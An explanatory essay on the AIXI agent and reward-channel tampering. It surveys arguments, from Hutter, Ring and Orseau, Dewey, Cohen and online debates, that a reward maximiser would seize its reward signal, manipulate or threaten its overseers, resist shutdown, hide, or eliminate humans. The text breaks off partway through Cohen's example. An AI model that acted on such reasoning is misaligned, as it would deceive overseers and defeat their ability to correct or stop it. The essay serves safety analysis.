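# Would an AIXI-style agent that controls its own reward still have to reckon with humans?

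## AIXI, its reward channel and the question of control

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts in a world it does not know in advance and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation that defines it, but theorists use it as a standard for what perfect reward-seeking would look like with unlimited computing. This makes it a useful test case for the worry that a machine trained with rewards might take control of its reward signal and give itself full reward whatever it does. The question is whether such a machine would still have to reckon with the people who run it, since they could switch it off, cut its electricity or computing, or stop paying for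 it.

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions. In each cycle, the agent acts, for example by moving a robot's limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives chess as an example of scarce reward, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's only information is the history of its own actions and the observations and rewards it received. Everything outside the agent, including people, counts as environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) writes that humans will be the environment and that they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round".

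Today's leading AI systems are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role, according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A theorem about AIXI therefore cannot yet be assumed to hold for any product.

### The decision rule

The simplest version of AIXI fits on one line. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

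$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. It reads most easily from the right.

Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs whose output matches both the history so far and the particular future being considered. Each of these programs has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior, which AIXI takes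 from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. The prior favours simple explanations but gives every computable one some weight. AIXI learns simply by dropping each program as soon as an observation contradicts it.

The square bracket contains only the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. It has no term for anyone's welfare or for how the rewards came about.

The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ do the planning. Each $\max$ is a choice by the agent, each $\sum$ an average over what the world might return. The order matters because the agent sees the answer to its first action before it picks its second. Suppose that two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that two cycles remain. In the world of the shorter program the left door pays 1 every time and the right door nothing; in the world of the longer one the right door pays 3 and the left nothing.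 The weights stand at four to one, or 80% and 20%. An agent that had to fix both moves beforehand would do best to go left twice, for an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. AIXI also goes left first, but a reward of 0 then refutes the shorter program and it switches to the right door, so its expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. (Going right first would give 2.0.)

The programs AIXI considers cover every computable world, including worlds in which a person sits beside the machine with a hand on the switch. If such a program fits the history and is short enough, AIXI takes the person into account when it plans, as it does any other part of its environment.

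*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly, as the best policy in a mixture of all candidate environments $\nu$. The mixture is $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$, where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of each environment.

Designers seldom know the agent's lifetime $m$, so they usually replace it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward by $\gamma$ for every cycle of delay. Hutter interprets $\gamma$ as the agent's probability of surviving each cycle, which would make this weighting the appropriate correction. The discount factor also sets a time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines how much weight the agent gives to a distant threat.

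AIXI is the best possible agent only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, but another agent may well do better in a single environment. Hutter illustrates this with two worlds in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The worlds differ only in which action leads where, so no agent can be sure of doing well in both. AIXI does predict reliably. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts Hutter's proof that AIXI's squared prediction errors, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound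 is about 693. It applies only to actions the agent actually takes.

The gap matters because the choice of prior can stop the agent from trying things. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter, which makes the agent strongly believe from the start that departing from a particular policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may then never depart from that policy and so never test the belief, even though nobody has threatened it.

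### From a person's judgement to a number

In AIXI's formula the agent simply receives its reward, but in an actual installation the reward has to travel to the agent. For example, a person might watch a robot on a screen, decide that it has done well and press a button. The button sends a pulse down a wire to a computer, where a program turns the pulse into the number 1, and the agent reads the 1. The whole path is the reward channel, and a skilled enough agent could intervene anywhere along it.

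| Stage | Ordinary working | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| View of the work | Camera and screen show the person what the robot did | Block the camera, or stage a scene that looks like good work |
| Judgement | The person decides whether the work deserves a reward | Deceive, flatter or threaten the person |
| Button | The person presses it after good work | Press it, or jam it down |
| Wire | It carries the pulse to the computer | Feed in a pulse from elsewhere |
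| Program and number | The program turns a pulse into a 1 | Rewrite the program, or overwrite the number |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule or program that turns information into reward, from tampering with the information that function receives. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves "wireheading" for rewriting the reward function's source code, and uses "feedback tampering" for influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Other writers use "wireheading" for all of these. Hutter had already written in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human "teachers", or by threatening them.

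All of these rest on a distinction Everitt and colleagues draw between intended reward, which encourages the task people had in mind, and observed reward, the number the agent actually receives. The square bracket in AIXI's equation contains only observed rewards.

Reward-channel hacking means taking control of the reward channel so that high reward comes in regardless of what happens in the world. This is narrower than what most people now call reward hacking, and two video games show the difference. In 2016 an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could score more by looping through three targets than by finishing the race. The scoring code worked exactly as its programmers had written it, but they had written it to reward the wrong thing. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a specific sequence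 of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues count the second kind of exploit as reward tampering and exclude mere "gaming" of a reward function.

The boat still has to play the game to score, and its programmers can change the scoring at any time. An agent that has secured its reward channel no longer needs anyone's approval to get its reward, so people can't control it by giving or withholding approval. They can only control it through what they can do to the machine itself.

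Everitt and colleagues cite experiments from 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats got so hooked on pressing the button that delivered the current that they forgot to eat and sleep. They controlled their reward but neglected what kept them alive. An agent that planned further ahead than a rat might not neglect its own survival.

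### Shutdown, resources and funding

The agent's overseers are the people or organisations that can stop it, limit it or end its funding. Their crudest means of control is shutdown. A captured channel delivers reward only while the agent is running, so switching the machine off ends all reward, however high it was. Hutter treats a robot with a flat battery this way. It stops operating, which he calls death, and gets zero reward from then on. He adds that such a robot may have worked perfectly until the battery was nearly empty, which leaves it too little time to learn how to look after itself. An overseer with a switch poses the same difficulty, since the agent cannot learn about shutdown by trial and error and would have to infer the danger from other evidence. AIXI also might not register the loss at all, because its mathematics places the agent outside the environment it acts on.

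Limits on resources leave the agent running but able to do less. AIXI can reckon with some of these limits as it does with any other fact about the world. If overseers cut the current to a robot's arm or unplug its network cable, its actions have smaller effects, and a good model of the environment predicts that. But ideal AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition. Veness and colleagues accordingly treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour for the case where the amount of computation does not matter, and Hutter counts separating learning efficiency from computing time among his key insights. A threat to take away half of AIXI's processors is therefore meaningful only for bounded versions of the agent.

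The first of these is Hutter's AIXItl, which has a time limit $t$ and a length limit $l$. It considers every program of up to $l$ bits that can, within $t$ steps, propose an action and estimate the reward to come. It keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate, runs them all in each cycle, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Computing time per cycle grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of permitted length doubles it, and at 100 bits the factor $2^l$ is already above $10^{30}$. Searching for the proofs takes further computation. AIXItl is computable, but in practice it is as impossible to build as AIXI. Reducing $t$ or $l$ leaves it with a poorer pool of programs to choose from.

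MC-AIXI, the version that Veness and colleagues built, runs on an ordinary workstation. It learns from a restricted family of models and samples possible futures instead of summing over all of them. How many samples it needs depends on the task. For near-optimal play in a four-cell maze, 250 simulated futures per move were enough, at 0.1 seconds a move. "Tiger", a game in which the agent should listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening either, took 25,000 simulations and 10.6 seconds per move. In a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, the score rose with both experience and the amount of search. So MC-AIXI gets less reward when its computing is cut. While learning, however, it planned only 4 cycles ahead in Pacman and 12 in a small grid world, so it could hardly take account of a shutdown a week away.

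The third lever is money, which people can use to make the agent's continued operation depend on useful output. Hutter mentions this link briefly when explaining why an agent's lifetime is hard to know. How long people are willing to run it, he notes, often depends on the quality of its output. He concludes only that designers should discount later rewards so that good outputs do not come too late. But a constant discount factor treats the chance of survival as the same in every cycle, whatever the agent does, whereas a funder's willingness to continue depends on results. An agent that has taken control of its reward channel has lost its original reason to do the work. The threat of losing its funding could give it a new reason to produce useful work, or to produce something the funder mistakes for useful work, or to find another way to pay for electricity.

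### Two meanings of "disregard"

Whether such an agent would disregard humans depends on what "disregard" means. One meaning is that the agent does not value them. By definition, AIXI maximises the sum of its rewards, so human welfare matters to it only where it changes those rewards. While people control the reward channel, they can make their welfare matter by rewarding the agent for serving it. They lose this ability once the agent controls the channel.

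"Disregard" can also mean that the agent has no need to take account of humans, and AIXI's definition settles much less about disregard in this sense. AIXI averages over everything the environment might do next, and that environment includes people with access to a power switch. It could therefore watch them closely while being indifferent to their welfare, just as a chess player can study every reply an opponent could make without caring about the opponent's happiness.

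An agent can watch people closely without being restrained by them. If it foresees a shutdown, it might go back to useful work, conceal what it has done, bargain, or disable the switch and the people near it. It chooses among these only by the expected sum of rewards. The remaining questions are whether the things people can still do to the agent after it has captured its reward channel change which action it chooses, and whether people would welcome that change.

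## What AIXI's inventor and his critics have argued

In April 2002 Hutter announced AIXI on an internet mailing list and asked for comments. The next day Wei Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, objected to how the model handles rewards. The agent presumably has aims beyond maximising an abstract number, but in the model those aims are located in the part of the environment's program that evaluates the agent's decisions and sends out rewards. Dai asked how that part could be clever enough for the job. He argued that unless it is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving anything real, as drug abusers do. He added that assuming the environment is smart enough only moves the problem elsewhere.

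Dai's condition is stricter than necessary in one respect, since judging work is often easier than doing it. A short program can tell whether a chess game has ended in checkmate, however strong the players are. But the condition is also insufficient. A more intelligent judge is harder to fool, but an agent could still overwrite the reward after the judge has issued it.

Dai proposed moving the evaluation from the environment into the agent, and giving the agent objectives about the state of the world instead of the information it receives. He pointed out that people have such objectives, since they care about things that will happen after they die. He expected the mathematics to be very difficult. AIXI has no objectives about the state of the world, so his objection applies to it whether or not his proposal can work.

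### The comparison with hard drugs

Dai later recalled that Hutter never answered his message, but Hutter did discuss the subject in a passage that appears both in his 2005 book and in the article he dated January 2003. The passage includes the warning, already mentioned, that agents may manipulate or threaten their human teachers. Hutter regards this as a general sociological problem that any intelligence superior to ours would cause, with "nothing specifically to do with AIXI". Where there are no humans to manipulate, for example because the reward serves the agent's survival, AIXI might hack its reward signal directly. Hutter thinks AIXI will probably resist doing so because hacking is unlikely to improve its long-term survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic consequences later.

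Hutter's reassurance therefore applies only when there are no humans to manipulate. In the ordinary case, where people are at the other end of the channel, he predicts that AIXI would manipulate and threaten them, and he gives no reason why it would hold back.

Hutter kept to this view in his 2012 survey, though more cautiously. He imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with an AIXI brain. Its reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level, with reward and punishment from teachers. He asks whether the robot would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answers "likely no", because the long-term reward would be small, adding "death" in brackets. He refers readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had reached a less comforting result. A viewer of a talk Hutter gave in 2010 reported that he claimed he could prove, in some cases but not all, that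 AIXI would not hack its reward.

The drug comparison works only if hacking shortens the agent's life, and Hutter gives little reason to think it does. A jammed reward button doesn't damage a robot's battery or motors the way heroin damages the user's body. His examples do suggest a better version of the argument. An animal's internal rewards also reflect the condition of its body, so an animal that silenced its hunger might starve. Similarly, a robot whose reward normally falls as its battery runs down would lose that warning once it had fixed the reward at its maximum. But AIXI also receives observations, so it could read the battery gauge, predict that a flat battery will stop the rewards, and keep recharging.

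AIXI may choose a hack even if it shortens the agent's life, because AIXI maximises total reward and survival matters only as a means to that. Suppose honest work would yield a reward of 0.5 per cycle for 1,000 cycles, a total of 500, while a hacked channel would yield 1 per cycle. Hacking is then the better choice if the agent expects to survive more than 500 cycles afterwards, half as long as it would have lasted without the hack.

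In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid wireheading, starting from a different explanation of why people refuse drugs. He argued that we foresee addiction changing our motives in ways that are bad by our current preferences. AIXI can't refuse to hack its reward signal for this reason, because its only current preference is for reward, and the hack satisfies that preference completely. An anonymous AIXI specialist, replying to critics of the model, used the drug comparison in the opposite way to Hutter, arguing that AIXI might well learn to hack its reward signal, as humans take drugs, and that this would be fine from AIXI's point of view.

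People could make hacking deadly for AIXI. If overseers switch off every machine they catch tampering with its rewards, hacking has catastrophic long-term consequences that AIXI would have to weigh. But unlike an addict, who can't remove the harm from heroin, an agent could hide the hack from its overseers or stop them from reaching the switch. So Hutter's argument gives AIXI a reason to abstain only as long as abstaining is the best way to avoid being switched off.

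### Did Hutter concede the point?

In 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that Hutter had changed his mind. He wrote that Hutter had realised, after some discussion with people from the institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". Yudkowsky was answering Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the institute, and presented Hutter as a rare AI designer who had specified his system precisely enough to see what was wrong with it.

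A reader who knew Hutter slightly wrote to ask him about this and reported his answer as "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky responded that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself" of things and need convincing again, but acknowledged that his own memory might be wrong. Carl Shulman, who had made a similar claim, remembered overhearing a conversation at a Singularity Summit that ended in agreement, but that conversation was with Jürgen Schmidhuber, the scientific director of the Swiss laboratory where Hutter worked when he published AIXI.

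Both versions of Hutter's opinion are therefore second-hand. The concession comes from Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation, and the denial from a message that a third person copied out. Hutter's published position falls between them, since he had written that intelligent agents may threaten their teachers, which is a weaker claim than that AIXI would kill them. The 2012 survey agrees with the denial, because in it he asks whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly, and says that many of his questions are essentially unexplored.

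To support his recollection, Yudkowsky said that Hutter had responded to the danger by inventing the "Azathoth Equation", a variant of AIXI with an extremely steep discount. This agent would stay in its box and press its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Nobody in the exchange produced the equation, and it does not appear in the words the reader quoted from Hutter.

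With one-second cycles and $\gamma = 0.8$, such a discount has a time scale of five seconds. An agent that has captured its reward channel and receives 1 every second values its whole future at $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. A shutdown 60 seconds away would eliminate all later reward, which the agent currently values at $5 \times 0.8^{60}$, or about 0.000008. It would not give up even a hundred-thousandth of one second's reward to prevent this. If the shutdown were two seconds away, the agent would lose $5 \times 0.8^{2} = 3.2$, well over half the value of its future, but it would have little time to prevent the loss.

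The steep discount thus removes most of the agent's motive to plan against overseers in advance, but not all of it. A loss of 0.000008 is still a loss, and an agent that could prevent the shutdown without giving up any reward would do so. The same discount also makes the agent useless for any task whose reward lies more than a few seconds ahead.

### What the agent does with the button

People who debated AIXI online made three different predictions about what the agent would do if it had a normal, patient discount and its hack succeeded. It might press its button and do nothing else, take the button somewhere safe, or remove the humans who could interfere.

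The argument for idleness is that every plan that includes pressing the button brings the same maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to do more than press it. This is true within a single cycle, but AIXI adds up rewards over its whole lifetime, and a button that works for 1,000 cycles yields ten times as much as one that works for 100. The plans are equally good only if they are equally likely to keep the button working. One participant expected idleness for a different reason, which was that AIXI does not believe its hardware is itself. It would therefore not see that pulling out the power cord ends its rewards, and it would press the button until it ran out of electricity. The participant added that it might still do a lot of damage before reaching that state.

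Another participant thought that the agent could make a long life unnecessary by following the reward pathway inward, from the button along the wires to the memory cells, until it found a change that gave it as much reward in one instant as an eternity of pressing. Hutter's definition rules this out for AIXI itself. It fixes a finite set of possible perceptions, which include the rewards, so there is a largest reward per cycle. Once the agent receives that in every cycle, it can increase its total only by lasting longer. An actual machine might have a reward counter that it could overwrite, and the definition doesn't cover that case.

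In a later discussion, someone asked why an agent willing to falsify its reward would not also falsify its predictions, since setting its estimated chance of survival to 100% would be much easier than defending itself against the world. Dai answered that the agent would use its current method of prediction to decide whether to make the change. Suppose it puts its chance of survival at 60%. It predicts that rewriting the estimate to 100% will leave the actual chance at 60%, so it has no reason to rewrite it. It does have a reason to seize the reward channel, because it predicts that doing so will bring high rewards.

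If the agent does care about lasting longer, it might discard most of its hardware, take the button and a large battery, and spend the rest of its existence in intergalactic space, where nobody would look for it. A participant who favoured this outcome asked why an agent that had everything it wanted would start a fight. Another replied that the agent would obviously have to eliminate any other agent with even a 0.00001% chance of taking the button away. A third said this was not obvious, because the agent could also lose the button by fighting.

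Some made-up numbers illustrate where they disagree. If the agent has a 2% chance of losing the button by hiding and a 5% chance by attacking, then hiding gives it 98% of a full run of rewards on average and attacking gives it 95%, so it should hide. But if victory also brings resources that keep the machine running longer, a run only 3.2% longer would make up the difference.

Much then depends on how useful extra resources are to an agent that only has to power a button and a small computer. The participant who doubted the case for conquest thought the agent could estimate what it would need for the expected lifetime of the universe and get it elsewhere. The opponent answered that more energy always gives more running time, so the agent could never have enough. The opponent added that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, perhaps one without the same fixation on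 its button. This second point seems to me stronger in practice, because it gives the agent a reason to act against people who could not stop it themselves.

The best-known argument for the violent outcome involves an asteroid. In it, a machine receives reward when its camera sees a happy puppy. Given a printer and some tape, the machine gets more reward by sticking a picture of a puppy over the lens than by following a real one around. If an asteroid were going to destroy the machine in 2036, its rewards would end, so it would design a rocket, perhaps hijack factories to build it, and coat the asteroid with aluminium so that sunlight pushed it off course. It would then go back to its picture. The participant who told this story ended by asking readers to imagine that the threat was instead a human who was going to unplug the machine in 2013.

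Critics objected that this was not a proof. AIXI's mathematics contains no action called "change the input wires", so the argument works only if some sequence of ordinary actions would change them. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose arm can reach the wires. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that works through every combination of moves, and a search that thorough would include the movements that change the wires. The argument also depends on AIXI counting its own destruction as a loss. One critic doubted that it would, because AIXI could delete its body from its model of the world and keep calculating rewards.

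If both assumptions hold, people are not safe merely because the agent has nothing against them, since it would act against the asteroid without hostility too. But unlike the asteroid, a person about to switch it off might be persuaded not to by useful work, or by the appearance of it. The participant who expected the agent to leave argued similarly that if humans were still a threat after the agent had seized its button, it would have no reason to stop doing what they wanted. Dealing with the human could then be easier than dealing with the asteroid, and might harm nobody.

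Orseau said in an interview that as soon as people can no longer threaten the agent or force it to do things their way, it can pursue its goal without any consideration for them and will see them only as tools. On this view, people have influence as long as their threat is credible, which also gives the agent a motive to end the threat.

### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Some people argue that no superintelligent AI will take on a task harder than hacking its own reward function. A hackable reward would then be a safeguard, because a system that became too capable would turn to rewarding itself before it did anything worse. One advocate added that superintelligence comes at the end of training, and that a system might discover how to hack its reward long before then. If so, safety researchers who make reward channels harder to hack could be doing harm by weakening the safeguard.

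Dai thought the valve would fail however the system behaved. If the system were motivated to protect its hacked rewards, it would try to stop its operators from shutting it down, and the only sure way to do that might be to take over everything. Without that motivation, it would sit passively, and its builder would switch it off and try a different design, which would probably still be unsafe. It also wouldn't help for safety researchers to leave the reward channel unsecured, because people want AI systems that do something other than hack their rewards, so other developers would secure it anyway.

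The advocate accepted that the builder would probably try again, and hoped that the process would end with a machine that killed its builder and wireheaded itself without killing everyone else. This offers little protection. Repeated attempts also mean that a builder who scraps every system that visibly stops working will keep both those that do not hack their rewards and those that hack them but still work well enough to avoid suspicion.

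### Hutter's later view

Hutter's own work moved away from the expectation that AIXI would abstain from wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the incentive to wirehead as something designers have to remove. Their agent uses the reward signal as evidence to learn a utility function, which measures how good different outcomes are. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to wirehead. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so designers don't have to list the forbidden actions. This partly provides what Dai had asked for in 2002.

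In 2020 Hutter and his co-authors wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody can get AIXI to solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". For this they cite Ring and Orseau, whose paper Hutter had added in 2012 to qualify his "likely no". Hutter gave the subject a single paragraph in 2005, but *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) devotes a chapter to the safety of artificial general intelligence.

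According to one listener, Hutter went further in a 2024 talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The listener reports that he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably wirehead. He then invited PhD students to prove or disprove the conjecture that the agent would continue to preserve itself even after wireheading, and would acquire power over resources to do so. A condensed transcript alongside the listener's comment includes a comparison between wireheading and drug-taking but not the conjecture, so the evidence that he proposed it is one person's summary.

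If the summary is accurate, Hutter kept the drug comparison but reversed its conclusion. In 2005 he expected AIXI to stay off the drug to protect its survival, but in 2024 he expected an agent to take the drug and then protect its survival so that it could keep taking it. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a specialist who admits to a career interest in a favourable view of AIXI finds it very hard to believe that AIXI would be friendly, since it pursues only its reward signal, and thinks it is possible to imagine how AIXI could defeat humanity.

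The listener offered a more optimistic conjecture. A perfect wirehead would keep changing its reward function until a simple feedback loop, with no thought and almost no resources, was enough to trigger the reward. The listener compared it to a man with a wire in his brain's pleasure centre who could also alter the pleasure centre until it no longer needed a body. A machine that fully succeeded at this would in effect kill itself. This could happen to a system that can rewrite what it maximises, but AIXI's formula is fixed, and every further cycle of full reward adds to its total. As long as AIXI counts shutdown as the end of those rewards, Hutter's conjecture is the more plausible of the two for AIXI.

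## Formal arguments that a reward maximiser takes over its reward signal

Most people who debated AIXI online assumed that the agent would seize its reward channel if it could, and argued about what it would do next. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau tried to derive the seizure from how such an agent makes decisions.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent's senses. Every observation passes through a program in the box that can alter it, and the agent writes that program as part of each action. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$ in cycle $t$, the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, where $d_t$ is the program it has chosen. At the start, the program changes nothing.

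The box stands for any shortcut a real machine might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. The paper makes this shortcut easy to take by assuming that the agent has explored enough to think a box probably exists, and that the inner environment cannot read the box's program, so nobody in the world can respond to what the program does. In this first setting, the paper also assumes that nothing can destroy the agent.

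The paper compares four agents. Like AIXI, each chooses the action with the highest expected total of some quantity, but the quantity differs for each agent.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward received over a fixed number of coming cycles | Sets its reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, the sooner the better | Shows itself observations that meet the goal |
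| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it can rule out by some later date | Does not use the box consistently |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent, and its case comes down to one inequality. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the reward per cycle it expects without using one. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle, since it brings full reward if the box is there. Not trying is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that honest behaviour would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

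$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 67% if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 and 91% if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work can delay the hack, but an agent that is certain of the box will use it whenever honest work yields less than the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent chooses the box even more readily. The value of its goal halves with every cycle of delay, so faking the goal quickly is worth more than reaching it slowly. Suppose it needs 20 cycles to reach the goal in the world, while 10 faked observations would satisfy it. By Ring and Orseau's inequality, it should use the box if it assigns the box a probability above $2^{10-20}$, or about 0.1%. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore doesn't help if the agent judges the goal by what it observes. This result shows why it matters that the objectives Dai asked for in 2002 were about the state of the world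 itself.

The prediction-seeking agent makes errors because the world is complicated. Once it believes that a box exists, it can avoid these errors by using the box to show itself something simple, such as a blank screen.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a blank screen or any other message it has written itself, because it already knows what the message will be. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau calls this the basic difference between knowledge and rewards, which an agent can easily fake. But he says the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds. In other worlds, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he concedes could well be called self-delusion. He was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version for worlds that involve chance.

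Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. That does not make it safe, because its utility function takes no more account of human welfare than AIXI's does. An agent designed to learn everything about the world might learn a lot by experimenting on people.

The paper also corrects the comparison with drugs. A drug user's judgement suffers, but the reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward and leaves the rest of each observation intact, so it can still reason and watch the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. Of the three agents that use the box, the reward-seeking agent, which is the most like AIXI, is therefore the best placed to notice somebody walking towards the power switch.

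### When the world can change the agent's code

In Ring and Orseau's second setting, the agent can lose its original program, because the inner environment stores the program and can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is there. Orseau told MIRI that tampering with source code is even easier than tampering with a human brain, and that future systems will probably face a huge number of attempts to crack or modify them.

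The paper introduces a fifth agent for comparison, the survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. It scores 1 in each cycle in which its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

To compare the survival agent with the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau take a simple case in which only two programs can occupy the machine: the reward-seeking agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. They also let the reward-seeking agent see the true reward alongside the altered one, so that it loses no information by using the box. While its code is in place, the agent sets the box to 1 and receives 1. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 in exactly the cycles when the original code is intact, which are also the cycles when the survival agent scores. If a plan keeps the code safe for 70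 of the next 100 cycles, both agents value it at 70. Because they rank every plan the same way, they behave identically.

This is the closest the early literature comes to a direct answer about the agent's overseers. The simpleton can represent any intervention that leaves the machine unable to collect reward, including a shutdown. After the hack, the agent no longer considers its original task, but it still accounts for anyone who might overwrite its code.

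Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments", rather than theorems and proofs, though they say they give proofs where they can. The inequality for the reward-seeking agent follows from its assumptions by a short calculation. They deduce the equivalence with the survival agent for the special case with two programs and an "optimal" agent that already knows exactly how its environment works. They then extend it to real-world agents "under reasonable circumstances", and consider it reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn about its environment would end up behaving the same way, but they prove neither extension. Their argument that the knowledge-seeking agent will avoid the box is also about the version that knows its environment.

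The special case assumes that death leaves the agent with no reward, because the simpleton always receives 0. Whether AIXI itself would expect no reward after a shutdown depends on how its prior treats the end of all observations.

Even where the equivalence holds, it does not determine how the agent would survive. The paper's discussion of the goal-seeking agent mentions hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to reach a safe state. These resemble the outcomes that the online debaters had argued over.

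In a lesser result, Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the punishment has stopped. If an agent believed its overseers' threat and saw no other way to protect its code, the threat could therefore restrain it long after they had lost the means to carry it out.

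### Replacing the people who give the reward

An agent can use the delusion box without harming anyone, since it alters a signal just outside its own senses and people can carry on as before. In Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, also from 2011, people are an obstacle to the agent. The paper starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines will repeatedly improve themselves, after which human values will fare well or badly depending on the machines' goals. A reinforcement learner can only be built to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want.

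Dewey argues that an agent like AIXI will look for and modify the parts of its environment that generate its rewards. If those parts are human users, the agent will try to replace them with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably.

Suppose a person is at the desk to reward good work in 700 of the next 1,000 cycles. A motor that holds down the reward button could deliver reward in every cycle. If the agent spends 100 unrewarded cycles building the motor, it will collect 900 rewards instead of 700. It gains by building the motor as long as the job takes fewer than 300 cycles. This is true even if the person is fair and the task is pleasant, because a conscientious supervisor still has to sleep and is therefore a less reliable source of reward than a motor.

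The agent can replace people in the reward channel without harming them, since they could simply leave. But they built the machine to do a job, and once they discover the motor they have a reason to remove it or switch the machine off. The sum above leaves out that response. If the agent foresees it, the supervisor becomes a possible threat to the motor, which is a more reliable source of reward than the supervisor was.

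### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already believes in its shortcut. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how it might come to believe in one. Their agent has to infer its goal from its observations, and they find that it can never separate the message about the goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

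Their example begins with a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the box is magic to set aside the separate problem that any real measurement of the state of the world might be flawed. Even a perfect measurement has to reach the agent, so Cohen points a camera at the box, runs software that recognises the digits, and feeds the result to the agent as its reward.

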